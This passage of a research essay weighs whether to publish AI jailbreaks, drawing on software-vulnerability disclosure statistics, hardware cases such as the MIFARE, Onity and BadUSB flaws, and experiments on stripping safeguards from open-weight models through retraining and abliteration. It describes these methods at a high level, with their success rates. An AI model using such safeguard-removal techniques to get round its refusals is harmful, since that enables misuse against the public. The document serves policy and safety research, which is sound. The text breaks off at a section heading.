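Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared attacks on flaws whose finders had published immediately with attacks on flaws whose finders had gone to the vendor or a security company first. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. These systems raise an alert when network traffic resembles a known attack. Immediate publication made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more of the firms, but the attacks also ended sooner,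 and their total number was about the same.

In their summary for the LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham attribute the earlier end of attacks to countermeasures. Defenders who hear about a flaw sooner protect themselves sooner, and attackers move on when their attacks stop working. They don't conclude that coordinated disclosure is better. The acceleration was stronger when many other flaws came out in the same period, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overstretched defenders. Like the honeypots, the alerts record attempted attacks, whether or not they succeeded. Both groups of flaws eventually became public, so the study can't show what would have happened if the finders had kept quiet.

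That depends on how often other people rediscover the same flaw, and Rescorla had only indirect evidence on this. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) examined 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and the flaws they used. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws that were still secret, and a flaw stayed secret for nearly seven years on average. This rate is much lower than most arguments for publication assume, but it counts only discoveries that became public, so it excludes any attacker who found one of these flaws and kept it secret.

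### What working exploit code adds

Few software flaws get public exploit code, but when they do, it usually comes quickly. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) checked 75,807 flaws over six years against two common repositories of exploits. Only 3,164 had public code. Half of those got it within two days of the flaw's publication, but some took far longer, which raised the mean to 91 days. Flaws with higher severity scores were only slightly more likely to get public code, while some types of flaw were much more likely to get it than others. The study didn't cover private exploits or what attackers did with the public ones.

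*Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* measured attacks on almost 60,000 software flaws from 2017 to 2020. The Cyentia Institute did the analysis, commissioned by Kenna Security, which sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first. About 6.5 percent of the flaws had public exploit code, and 3.7 percent were attacked. Among the attacked flaws, those with public code attracted nearly 15 times as much activity, across six times as many organisations. Among flaws that let an attacker run programs remotely, the ratio of activity was nearly 30 to one.

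Kenna Security also compared exploit code published before a patch with code published afterwards. When the code came first, attacks came an average of 98 days earlier, and organisations took an average of 63 days to patch instead of 53. The signatures that security products use to recognise attacks also came out later. Kenna Security concludes that releasing exploits before patches harms defenders.

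The conclusion is plausible, but the 98-day figure probably overstates the harm. The analysts timed attacks from the day the patch came out, so a late patch makes attacks look early even if the attackers moved at their usual pace. Some exploit code may also have come out before the patch because attacks were already under way.

### Serious flaws attract both publication and attacks

Attackers prefer flaws that are easy to exploit and affect popular software, and so do researchers who write exploit code. Attackers would therefore target flaws with public exploit code more often even if they never used that code.

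Kenna Security's percentages imply that 20 percent of flaws with public code came under attack, compared with about 2.6 percent of the others. This difference could arise even if publishing code had no effect on attacks. In an invented example, 1,000 of 10,000 flaws are attractive targets. Attackers exploit 30 percent of the attractive flaws and 1 percent of the rest, whether or not anyone publishes code. Researchers publish code for 50 percent of the attractive flaws and 2 percent of the rest. Then 680 flaws have public code, and attackers exploit about 152 of them, or 22 percent. Of the 9,320 flaws without public code, they exploit about 238, or 2.6 percent. These rates are close to the real ones.

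Working code probably has some effect, since it reduces the skill an attack requires, but the true effect is probably much smaller than the 15-fold difference. Restricting the comparison to remotely exploitable flaws doesn't solve the problem, because some of those flaws may be in far more widely used software than others.

Arora and colleagues, like Bilge and Dumitras, followed the same flaws before and after publication, which controls for fixed differences between flaws, such as popularity. This method doesn't correct for cases where attacks led to publication, or where publication made existing attacks easier to detect. Bilge and Dumitras reduced the second problem by searching old records.

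All three biases can also affect jailbreak research. People will try hardest to jailbreak the most capable and popular models, and researchers will write about the techniques that work best on those models. If misuse rises after a paper comes out, the model's popularity may explain part of the rise.

### How quickly attacks come now

Recent figures suggest that attackers have become much faster. The security company DeepStrike cites estimates by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, that the average time from disclosure to attack was 32 days for flaws from 2021 and 2022 and five days for flaws from 2023. In Mandiant's 2026 report, the average was minus seven days, meaning the average attack began before there was a patch.

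This decline is less informative about the effect of publication than it appears, because some attacks began before the flaw was disclosed. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation, found that 28.96 percent of the flaws first exploited in 2025 were attacked on or before the day their CVE entry appeared. Bright Defense's *80+ Zero-Day Exploit Statistics* puts the 2024 figure at 23.6 percent. A few of those attackers may have read about the flaw elsewhere first. The rest learned nothing new from publication, which may have been the first warning defenders received.

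The timing of attacks that follow disclosure has been steadier. StackHawk (2026), another security company, reports Google's finding that 12 percent of these attacks began within a day of the patch, 29 percent within a week and 56 percent within a month. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* found that 44 percent of 473 exploited flaws from 2019 were attacked within 30 days of the patch. Bilge and Dumitras found 42 percent within 30 days of disclosure for 2008 to 2011. The three samples differ, but together they suggest that these attacks now begin only moderately sooner.

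Averages for recent years also look too short because the late attacks haven't happened yet. StackHawk acknowledges this but wrongly argues that it can't pull an average below zero. It can when the average includes attacks from before disclosure. Suppose attackers exploit one flaw 20 days before its disclosure, another 10 days before and a third 90 days after. The average is 15 days before disclosure until the third attack happens, which moves it to 20 days after.

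The measured interval also depends on which event marks its end. VulnCheck's *Exploitation Timelines* counts to the day when evidence of exploitation first became public, which may be well after the attack. Zero Day Clock, a website that charts the shrinking interval, includes the dates on which people posted proof-of-concept code (an initial demonstration that an exploit works) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its "time to exploit" therefore partly measures how quickly researchers publish.

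Most flaws still never come under attack. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of flaws, much the same share as before. Kenna Security's figure was 3.7 percent, but the two companies use different evidence of attacks, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean the share has fallen. If the share stays constant while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too.

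AI's effect on the time between disclosure and attack is harder to isolate. As Landolt and colleagues argue, AI agents can now turn a patch into an attack in hours, which should shorten that time. But Mandiant's average had already dropped to five days for flaws from 2023, when AI models were far worse at writing exploits, so AI can't explain the whole trend. AI also helps defenders find and fix flaws. The clearest change so far is in the number of flaws, which may itself matter for disclosure if attackers still benefit from busy periods as they did in Mitra and Ransbotham's data.

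### Which findings apply to released weights

The honeypot study includes a small economic model that helps to separate the effects of disclosure that depend on a patch from those that don't. An attacker who launches k attacks expects to gain

ρkn(1 − θ),

where ρ is the value of a successful attack, n is the share of computers that have the flaw, and θ is the share of those that their owners have patched. The attacker's costs are C₀ + ck, where C₀ is the cost of writing or obtaining an exploit and c is the cost of each attack. Publishing a flaw lowers C₀, and publishing working code lowers it further. Patching raises θ, until attacking is no longer worth the trouble.

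Publication still lowers C₀ for someone who jailbreaks a private copy of a model, but θ does not affect the gain. The findings on software therefore apply only in part.

| Effect of disclosure in software | Does it depend on a patch? | Does it apply to released weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors respond sooner | Yes | Only to future models and to copies the developer hosts |
| Users protect themselves | Mostly | Only to deployers who want the safeguards to hold |
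| Attacks end sooner | Mostly | Not to private copies |
| Attackers take up the flaw sooner | No | Probably, but the size of the effect is unknown |
| Working code brings in more attackers | No | Probably, but the size of the effect is unknown |
| Defenders detect attacks | No, but they have to see the traffic | To hosted services and deployers, not to private copies |

Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure left the total number of attacks unchanged because attacks started earlier but also ended earlier. This result is a poor guide for open-weight models, because publishing a jailbreak could make misuse of private copies start earlier without making it end earlier, which would increase total misuse. The pressure on vendors that Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang measured also loses most of its value when it can only improve later models.

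In Kenna Security's data, organisations took about 22 days to fix half the flaws in Google and Microsoft products, and about 900 days to fix half of those in Linux and SAP. The pace of attacks varied much less between vendors, so products that were hard to update stayed exposed for longer. For Siemens, which makes industrial equipment, fixes were ahead of attacks for only three months out of 24. Private copies of a model are even harder to update.

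The findings on how attackers learn from publication are a better guide to jailbreaks, because they don't depend on a patch being available. Attackers respond to publication, often within weeks, and working code probably helps more of them take part. Publication should also increase misuse of AI models, but the 15-fold and 100,000-fold figures shouldn't be applied to jailbreaks. A software exploit may have to be adapted to each target and may require a way into the victim's network, whereas a person with a jailbroken model only needs to run it. However, the model's answers are rarely enough to cause serious harm.

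Ablon's low rate of rediscovery doesn't transfer well to jailbreaks either. Her data cover many different programs, whereas people looking for jailbreaks mostly test the same few models. Jailbreaks are probably rediscovered more often, but data on software can't show how much more often.

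## Case reports of flaws that could not be fully repaired

The statistics on software mostly cover flaws that a vendor could patch. Hardware flaws are more like flaws in released weights, because fixing a transit card, car key, hotel lock or USB stick usually means replacing it, and there may be millions of owners. Researchers have had to decide whether to publish flaws in all four of these products. A fifth case concerns freely available AI tools that can redesign dangerous proteins so that DNA suppliers fail to recognise them. None of the five cases involves a jailbreak, but in each one the people responsible could repair only part of the problem.

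### MIFARE Classic: a transit card

In 2008, transport operators in the Netherlands and London sold tickets on the MIFARE Classic, a contactless card with a chip made by the Dutch company NXP. The Dutch government and others also used the card to control access to buildings. That March, a Radboud University group led by Bart Jacobs showed that the chip had serious weaknesses. According to Radboud University Nijmegen (2008), the university immediately told NXP and the Dutch government in confidence. The group withheld the details to give them time to act, sent NXP its article in June, and planned to publish at a conference in October.

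NXP went to court in early July to stop the article. The judge barred the researchers from speaking while the case went on, according to Computable's *Krakers ov chipkaart mogen publiceren* (2008), a report in the Dutch trade press. Before the hearing, Computable reported that the university had offered to let an arbitrator decide the publication date and that NXP had not accepted.

According to the legal news service Out-Law, NXP argued that attacking the card took expertise even for someone who knew its secret algorithm, but would become easy if attack software and equipment reached the public. NXP also argued that some customers could not change their systems within a few months. Both points are plausible, but the danger of ready-made software is mainly a reason to withhold software, and the university was asking to publish a scientific article.

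The court in Arnhem rejected NXP's request on July 18. By the university's account, the judge held that freedom of expression covered the article, that society needs to learn about a product's shortcomings to act on them, and that the university had acted with due care. SecureIDNews' *Dutch court denies NXP injunction* (2008) adds that the court weighed free speech against NXP's commercial interests. Press coverage collected in UVA Security Research Group's *NXP Lawsuit* (2008) says that a court may restrict speech only to prevent an urgent and obvious threat to society.

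The article came out in October as planned. The blog djtechnocrat (2008) quotes the researchers' warning that the risk was especially serious where all the cards and readers in a system share one key, as they may in an office building. A building manager could act on that warning without waiting for NXP.

An injunction would have protected less than NXP hoped. SecureIDNews' *Nohl* (2008) reported that Karsten Nohl, then a graduate student at the University of Virginia, had already worked with others to break the same algorithm. He called the lawsuit a "terrible decision". These accounts all date from 2008, so they can't show how much fraud followed or how quickly operators replaced their cards.

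### Megamos Crypto: a car immobiliser

Five years later, an English court reached the opposite decision. Megamos Crypto is a chip in car keys that is meant to stop the engine from starting without the right key. *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (Verdult, Garcia and Ege, 2015) described weaknesses in the chip's encryption and in how it checks that a key is genuine. The paper was due to appear at the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading academic conference, in August 2013.

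According to Bitdefender, a security company, the researchers told EM Microelectronic, the Swiss company that made the chip, about the flaw in 2012 and told Volkswagen in May 2013. This gave the chip maker about nine months before the conference and Volkswagen about three. Volkswagen sued to stop the unedited paper, while the researchers insisted on publishing it in full. York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al* recounts that Mr Justice Birss granted an interim injunction, an order that applies until a full trial decides the dispute.

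The order, dated June 25, 2013, covered the paper's technical contents. The researchers withdrew the paper, and Verdult prepared a conference talk that left out the paper's technical core. Verdult and colleagues also published a cryptographic hash of the finished text, a short fingerprint from which nobody can reconstruct the original. The hash let them prove later that they had written the paper in 2013. Researchers who withhold a jailbreak could use the same method to protect their claim to the discovery without revealing it.

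The injunction delayed publication by two years. USENIX published the paper in a supplement to the 2013 proceedings, and the researchers presented it on August 12, 2015. Verdult told Bloomberg that they had removed a single sentence, which explicitly described one component.

The delay helped somewhat. The Dutch law firm SOLV quotes the paper as saying that measures now existed against two of the attacks, which worked on badly configured keys. A shorter article, *Cryptanalysis of the Megamos Crypto Automotive Immobilizer* (2015), adds that knowledgeable users can themselves reduce the risk from some of the attacks. Neither remedy replaces the chip's encryption in cars already on the road.

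It is harder to judge how much the injunction kept from car thieves. According to the researchers, a program containing the secret algorithm had been on the internet since 2009. A thief with enough skill could have started from the same program, but finding the weaknesses took specialists, and the court kept their results private. The paper was most likely to help people who could follow it but could not have written it, the group Shevlane and Dafoe place in the "Goldilocks zone". The published accounts don't link any theft to the paper, though most date from the year it came out.

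The two rulings were preliminary, came from different legal systems and rested on different facts. Neither court measured the harm that publication would cause. For these reasons, the rulings are not a judgment on publication in general.

### Onity: hotel locks

In the Onity case, criminals probably used the published method. Cody Brocious, a software developer at Mozilla, found two flaws in electronic locks that Onity had sold for four to five million hotel rooms. Security Magazine's *Hacker Will Expose Potential Flaw in Four Million Hotel Room Locks* (2012) announced his July 24 talk at the Black Hat security conference, where he showed that a small homemade device could open the locks.

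In September, thieves broke into rooms at a Hyatt hotel in Houston. White Lodging, which managed the hotel, believed the thieves had used such a device, according to Hospitality Technology's *Locking Hack Draws Fire for Both Hotel and Vendor*. The company inferred this by elimination, because the hotel found no sign of forced or picked locks and its records showed no staff key opening the doors (SiliconANGLE, 2012). Infopackets' *Lock Hacker Carries Out Texas Crime Spree* mentions the arrest of a man suspected of several of the thefts. The blog Grits for Breakfast (2012), citing the Houston Chronicle, puts the number of hotels at three and says that other people had by then refined the technique and built easily concealed versions.

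Onity said that it had developed mechanical and technical remedies and that two independent security firms had tested them. Brocious doubted that anything short of replacing hardware would work. Infopackets reports that repairs were slow, that some hotels simply blocked physical access to the vulnerable part of the lock, and that there was a dispute over whether Onity or the hotels should pay. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Hotel Lock Security Vulnerability is Reminder of Government's Ambiguous Role* reports that Hyatt, Marriott and IHG began replacing the circuit boards.

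The method became public in July, the burglaries came by September, and the repairs lagged behind, which looks like a failure of full disclosure. But the ACLU reports that White Lodging learned of the flaw only from a Forbes article about Brocious's research. LSI, a company that trained law enforcement, intelligence and military staff, had known of security flaws in hotel locks without telling the public. The ACLU considers it almost certain that the Onity flaw would have stayed secret without Brocious's talk.

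That secrecy would have left guests exposed to anyone who already knew the method, but probably to far fewer people than after July. Bilge and Dumitras found the same pattern in attacks on software. Advance notice would also have been useful to Onity's customers. If the hotel chains had heard about the flaw several months before the talk, they could have started replacing circuit boards before burglars learned the method.

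### BadUSB: a flaw in a standard

Nohl, who had criticised NXP for trying to block publication, withheld material himself in 2014. At Black Hat that August, he and Jakob Lell of SRLabs demonstrated "BadUSB", in which an attacker reprograms an ordinary USB device so that a computer mistakes it for a different kind of device. SRLabs wrote in *USB peripherals can turn against their users* that no effective defences were known and that antivirus programs couldn't inspect the software running inside USB devices. SRLabs did not release its reprogrammed software, but it published a limited demonstration for Android devices that people could use to test their defences.

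The two explanations for holding back the code don't fit together easily. Nohl told the BBC that he wanted to give manufacturers time to find a remedy (*Attack code for 'unpatchable' USB flaw released*), but SC Magazine's *Researchers release BadUSB code at DerbyCon* says that he withheld it because no easy patch existed. Extra time was of little use to manufacturers if they had no remedy to work towards.

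The secrecy ended after about two months. Adam Caudill and Brandon Wilson rebuilt the attack for one model of chip and published their code after a talk at the DerbyCon conference in late September. They called the release full disclosure, and Wilson told the audience that "nothing is being held back", but the release was partial. According to *On The Ethics of BadUSB* (Caudill, 2014), they had chosen modest changes that would prove the point without endangering users, and they refused to release any code that could spread from one device to another.

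Caudill argued that manufacturers were dismissing the problem and that defenders couldn't prepare for an attack they couldn't test. He thought the release did not increase the risk to ordinary users at all, because people skilled enough to turn the code into something dangerous could already have managed without it. He hoped publicity would push manufacturers to make devices that accept only authorised software changes, but admitted this would take years to matter because so many old devices were in use.

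Nohl agreed that full disclosure can motivate companies, but he did not think it would in this case. The weakness lay in the USB standard, which no single manufacturer could change, so it was "unclear who would feel pressured". His objection also applies to safeguard removal if the weakness lies in how developers generally train models to refuse, rather than in one company's mistake. However, a large AI developer can change its methods more freely than a USB manufacturer can change a shared standard.

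Criminals later attacked companies with malicious USB devices. The FBI warning *FIN7 Cyber Actors Target US Businesses Through USB Keystroke Injection Attacks* (January 6, 2022) describes a criminal group that had been mailing the devices to American businesses since at least February 2020, along with teddy bears, counterfeit gift cards or fake letters about COVID-19. The group aimed to install ransomware. The FBI and news coverage such as The Record's *FBI* called the devices "BadUSB", which makes the attacks look like a consequence of the research.

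They probably weren't. The FBI found that the group used cheap commercial products designed to imitate keyboards, not reprogrammed memory sticks. Degen points out in *BadUSB isn't always BadUSB* that such products were on sale years before Nohl's talk, cost about as much as a normal memory stick, and were easier to program. An attacker who wants to mail a malicious device to a stranger has little reason to use the harder technique. In the worked example's terms, the added harm u was small for this kind of attack because a good substitute already existed.

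This supports Caudill's view of the risk, though it doesn't prove that nobody used his code, because a careful attacker who reprogrammed someone's own device would be hard to detect. His hope of pressuring manufacturers has less support. After some of the later attacks had made the news, Degen still described the flaw as impossible to patch in current hardware and urged manufacturers to adopt a fix that SRLabs had suggested.

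### AI-designed proteins: partial fixes, then tiered access

Biologists order custom DNA from specialised companies, which screen the orders for genes that come from dangerous organisms or encode toxic proteins. In October 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann at Microsoft found that open-source AI tools could rewrite the toxin ricin into versions that screening software might not recognise. Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project* dates the first technical report to October 27. Two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, tested thousands of these designs against their own systems, which missed them.

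According to participants in a Microsoft Research podcast, a White House biosecurity official called the finding the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, and the team followed the way computer security handles such flaws. It worked in confidence with suppliers and screening companies, and extended the tests to 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins. In about July 2024, once updated software was available, it told DNA suppliers worldwide about the flaw through their industry association. A preprint followed that December, and the full paper appeared in *Science* on October 2, 2025.

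eWeek's *'Up to 100%' of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that the updates raised average detection to 72 percent and caught nearly all of the most hazardous designs. It also notes that some suppliers don't screen orders at all. The average understates how effective the updates are, because it includes designs that would probably not work. Which designs would work is a prediction, because nobody made any of the redesigned toxins for the study.

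Of the five cases, this one is the closest to open-weight models. The design tools were already public and nobody could recall or patch them, so defenders strengthened defenses at the companies that turn designs into DNA. Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that worked on the study, says in the podcast that a biological design can't hurt anyone until someone physically makes it, a safeguard that cybersecurity lacks in such a clear form. Only some misuses of a language model face a similar checkpoint. Someone who wants a dangerous pathogen may still need a supplier, unlike someone who wants a fraudulent email.

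The team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts about publication, and got contradictory advice. Some wanted everything published so that people could check and extend the work, while others feared giving instructions to attackers. The team withheld the more sensitive details from the manuscript and explained why, but the journal's reviewers still asked for some of them.

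An earlier group faced a similar choice after its AI tool proposed 40,000 molecules predicted to have the properties of nerve agents. The group published a warning but withheld the chemical structures, as David Relman of Stanford recalls in Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025). Publishing only a warning protects the details but prevents other scientists from checking the result.

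The protein team settled on tiered access instead. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains how it works:

1. The team sorted its data and code by potential hazard, from low-risk summaries to critical software.
2. A researcher who wants restricted material applies to IBBIS, stating their identity, affiliation and intended use.
3. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work.
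4. Approved applicants sign an agreement, including a promise not to pass the material on, before they receive anything.
5. If the risk subsides, the material can become public. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation takes over.

The team decided what to restrict by assessing attacker uplift separately for each piece of data in the paper, asking whether publishing it would change the risk at all. Alexanian says this approach allowed the team to publish more, and the *Science* paper contains much information that the preprint left out. Even the preprint had impressed some scientists who were used to warnings about AI and biosecurity with little data behind them.

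Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. Few people who find a jailbreak could pay for that or recruit an expert committee. An agreement also can't undo a leak by an approved user. Because the team built its method from open-source tools, restricting the data slows a capable attacker but doesn't stop one. The restriction most reliably keeps out people who could run finished software but not assemble it.

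The restrictions were still in force in July 2026, when *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated software on a harder version of the problem. Two of the four screening tools handled it without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. Laboratory work with harmless proteins also suggested that it is hard to use current design tools to make a protein that evades the updated screening and still works. But Wittmann and colleagues expect this kind of screening to fail if the design tools improve enough, and no replacement is ready. How long the fix lasts therefore depends on progress in AI tools that the screening companies don't control.

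There may also be very few attackers to stop. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience told NPR that his company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. The absence of known misuse is therefore weak evidence that tiered access works, since there might have been none after full publication either. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, praised the study but worried about vulnerabilities nobody has found yet.

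### Secrecy, replacement and misuse compared

| Case | How long the details stayed private | What owners could do | Misuse of the published material |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIFARE Classic | About seven months, by the researchers' choice | Change cards or systems, which took some longer than the embargo | Unknown; the accounts from 2008 are too early |
| Megamos Crypto | Two years under a court order; one sentence never published | Correct some badly configured keys | No theft tied to the paper in the published accounts |
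| Onity | Not after the talk in July 2012 | Replace circuit boards or block access | Probable, within about two months |
| BadUSB | About two months, until another team published code | Little for existing devices | The best-documented attacks used other products |
| AI-designed proteins | Sensitive data still restricted in July 2026 | Update screening software | No known case |

Secrecy was hard to maintain wherever someone else could repeat the work. Nohl and Lell withheld their code but explained the idea, which was enough for Caudill and Wilson to reproduce the attack. Bostrom would call this an idea hazard. Many jailbreaks are simpler to rebuild than a USB attack, so a researcher who withholds the code but explains the method may delay others by only a few weeks. The protein team has had more success with secrecy, partly because it needed to keep the general finding secret only until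 updated screening software was available. Since publishing the full paper, it has restricted only the more sensitive data, methods and software.

How fast owners repaired the product depended on who would suffer from the flaw. Hotel chains had guests to protect and rooms to sell, so they started replacing parts despite the expense and a disagreement with Onity over the bill. A maker of USB sticks loses little when a stranger uses one of its products in an attack, which may be why publicity had so little effect in that case. Among users of an open-weight model, only downstream deployers resemble the hotel chains.

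The Onity flaw was also unusually attractive to criminals because the device was cheap, the method was easy to copy, and it let burglars into hotel rooms more discreetly than most other methods could. BadUSB was less attractive because attackers had an easier alternative. One more way to strip the safeguards from an ordinary open-weight model would resemble BadUSB, while the first technique to defeat a tamper-resistant model would be more like the Onity device.

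These comparisons suggest explanations but can't establish them. The five cases are included because they became well known, through lawsuits, burglaries or an article in a leading journal. Nobody writes a case report about a flaw that a researcher published to no effect, or one that a researcher kept quiet and nobody else found. Even a random sample of five cases would be too small to estimate precisely how often publication leads to misuse. If publication had led to misuse in one of the five, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from under 1 percent to about 72 percent.

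None of the cases shows what would have happened if the researchers had chosen differently. Burglars might have learned about the Onity flaw from someone who had taken one of LSI's classes. Car thieves might have worked out the Megamos attack during the two years of the injunction. Misuse is also easier to detect in some cases than in others. A hotel lock records the keys that open it, so a missing entry gave investigators a clue, but a reprogrammed USB device may leave no clue.

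### Where the comparison with models breaks down

The Houston burglar had to enter a hotel and risk arrest for each theft. Someone using a model with its safeguards removed can try thousands of requests in private, and takes a comparable risk only when they act on the answers.

Physical products are also eventually replaced. If hotels replaced a fifth of their remaining faulty locks each year, only about a third would be left after five years, and burglars would have less use for the published method every year. Model weights don't wear out, so a copy will work as well in five years as it does today.

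Old models become less useful relative to new ones. Suppose a model stripped of its safeguards scores 60 on a scale of usefulness for a harmful task, and the best alternative available to the same person scores 40. The technique that removed the safeguards adds 20 points. If a newer model that scores 70 becomes available without safeguards, the old technique adds nothing, even though the old model is as capable as before. But if all the better models are hosted and well protected, the best alternative may stay at 40, and the old technique would still add 20 points.

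Releasing a better model therefore protects less than replacing a faulty lock. A burglar's device is useless at a hotel that has replaced its last faulty lock, but an attacker can keep the old model and try the same technique on the new one.

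## Experiments on how much a new jailbreak adds for attackers

### The argument that it adds almost nothing

Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards with methods that researchers published years ago. If those methods work, a new jailbreak only gives them another way to do what they already could. In the worked example's terms, u is then close to zero, so even a small benefit to future models justifies publishing.

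AI developers reason in a similar way when they decide whether to release a model. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, as they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget of millions of dollars, retrained the model to stop refusing, and then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. Because OpenAI could do little after release, the researchers gave extra weight to "differential harm", the harm a model makes possible beyond what existing technology allows.

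By that measure, the model added little. In outside biology tests, the retrained version scored about three to five points higher than an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most biology evaluations another open model already scored about as well. OpenAI was judging its own release, but the comparison probably overstates the retrained model's lead, because Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the rival models. Moonshot used similar reasoning in October 2026 when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. It had removed cyber-related training data and said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026).

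These comparisons are between different models, but the relevant comparison for a jailbreak is between the same model with and without the new technique. Most experiments on safeguards were designed to answer other questions. We can still use them to test the argument, which holds only if known methods work on the model, leave it useful, and are within the attacker's reach.

### How well known methods work

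Adam Hadley's article for the Combating Terrorism Center recounts that in 2023 researchers nearly eliminated refusals in a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. (Parameters are the individual numbers that make up a model's weights.)

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the University of Waterloo and the nonprofit FAR.AI, is the broadest recent test, covering nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. For each combination of model and kind of tampering, the researchers ran 40 trials and kept the most harmful version that had lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. An automated grader scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. All 21 models scored at least 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering.

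The differences between methods better show how much publishing a new one could help attackers. The most effective method, a fairly recent one that combines retraining with jailbreak techniques, averaged 0.84, while two simpler kinds of retraining averaged 0.82 and 0.81. Someone who already knew how to retrain a model would therefore have gained very little, on average, from the newer method. It was the best method for 14 of the 21 models, so for the other seven an attacker would have done as well or better with another method.

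Even the first removal method sometimes accounts for only part of the final score. One Mistral model already scored 0.64 for compliance with harmful requests before anyone tampered with it, and 0.90 afterwards.

The 21 models in the main experiment had at most about eight billion parameters, and five were hardened variants of a single Llama model, though the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes the 21 as among the most popular. Hossain and colleagues also ran a few preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, which scored between 0.86 and 0.93. The largest open models are far bigger. *Automated draft from LLL*, a weak source because it is a machine-written summary, says a tester cut refusals in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 from 100 to 5 percent in about ten hours, for under $500 of computing.

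There is better evidence that known methods sometimes fall short. The developer of a newer method for editing weights had claimed that older ones increasingly fail on recent models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested this claim on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release. Young edited all of them using the same limited search for good settings, then counted how many of 972 harmful requests each model still refused.

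The results varied widely between pairs. After editing with the older methods, the newer releases refused from 1 percentage point less to 37 points more than their predecessors. With the newer method, the range was from 26 points less to 34 points more. The newer method worked better on recent releases of Gemma and OLMo but worse on Qwen, and it was run only once per model. The results also depended on the test questions. The newer Gemma model's apparent resistance to the older methods came from requests for malicious code, and the result was reversed on public sets of harmful prompts.

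A new removal method can help attackers when a particular model resists the old ones, but the release date alone isn't enough to identify those models. Young's search was also limited, so their resistance may be less durable than it looks. A determined attacker can search for longer or retrain the model instead.

### The value of old methods on more capable models

A removal method makes a model willing to use what it knows. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* measures how much difference this makes as models grow. In it, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. They estimated each model's "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying two rates:

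effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

Multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons measured accuracy, and open-ended harmful requests measured compliance. The "safety gap" is how much the product of accuracy and compliance changes when the safeguards are removed. In biology, most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5 percent of harmful requests, while the versions without safeguards complied with up to 95 percent. Accuracy rose from about 55 percent in the smallest Llama model to about 85 percent in the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it.

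Suppose that both the smallest and the largest model comply with 5 percent of requests before stripping and 95 percent afterwards. Multiplying each model's score by the 0.90 increase in compliance gives a gap of about 0.50 for the small model (0.55 × 0.90) and 0.77 for the large one (0.85 × 0.90). The real difference between the models may be greater, because random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right, which inflates the small model's score by a larger proportion.

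The danger grew here because the models improved, while the methods for removing their safeguards stayed the same. A paper on removing safeguards therefore becomes more useful to attackers as new models improve, if its method still works on them. This means the first effective method matters much more than the tenth.

Dombrowski and colleagues caution that their measure is only a proxy. They had no set of realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and publishing one would itself have been hazardous. A model might also answer harmless test questions correctly but handle dangerous requests badly.

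### What models provide without any jailbreak

A jailbreak also adds less if the model often helps without one. The Tech Against Terrorism benchmark, which Hadley describes in the Combating Terrorism Center article, gives some idea of how often that happens. The team graded nearly 2,500 responses from 23 open-weight and four closed models. It sent each prompt once, without a jailbreak or a follow-up question.

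The models fully refused in 57 percent of cases, and in another 15 percent they warned about the danger and then answered anyway. They complied with 17 percent of prompts that stated a harmful purpose and 42 percent of those that claimed to be for research. They refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations.

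The two stripped models had compliance rates of 89 and 100 percent. Compared with these results, those rates suggest that removing safeguards makes a large difference for explosives and a smaller one for operational security, where many ordinary models were already helpful. The comparison is rough because it includes only two stripped models and the pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the team had identified.

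About a third of all responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would return. The team measured this by having software search the web for the same information and grading the difference. This method is a sensible way to test whether AI models help terrorists more than search engines do, but it doesn't measure what a new jailbreak adds, because an attacker without the new jailbreak might use an old one or a model stripped of its safeguards instead of a search engine.

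### Whether jailbroken models remain useful

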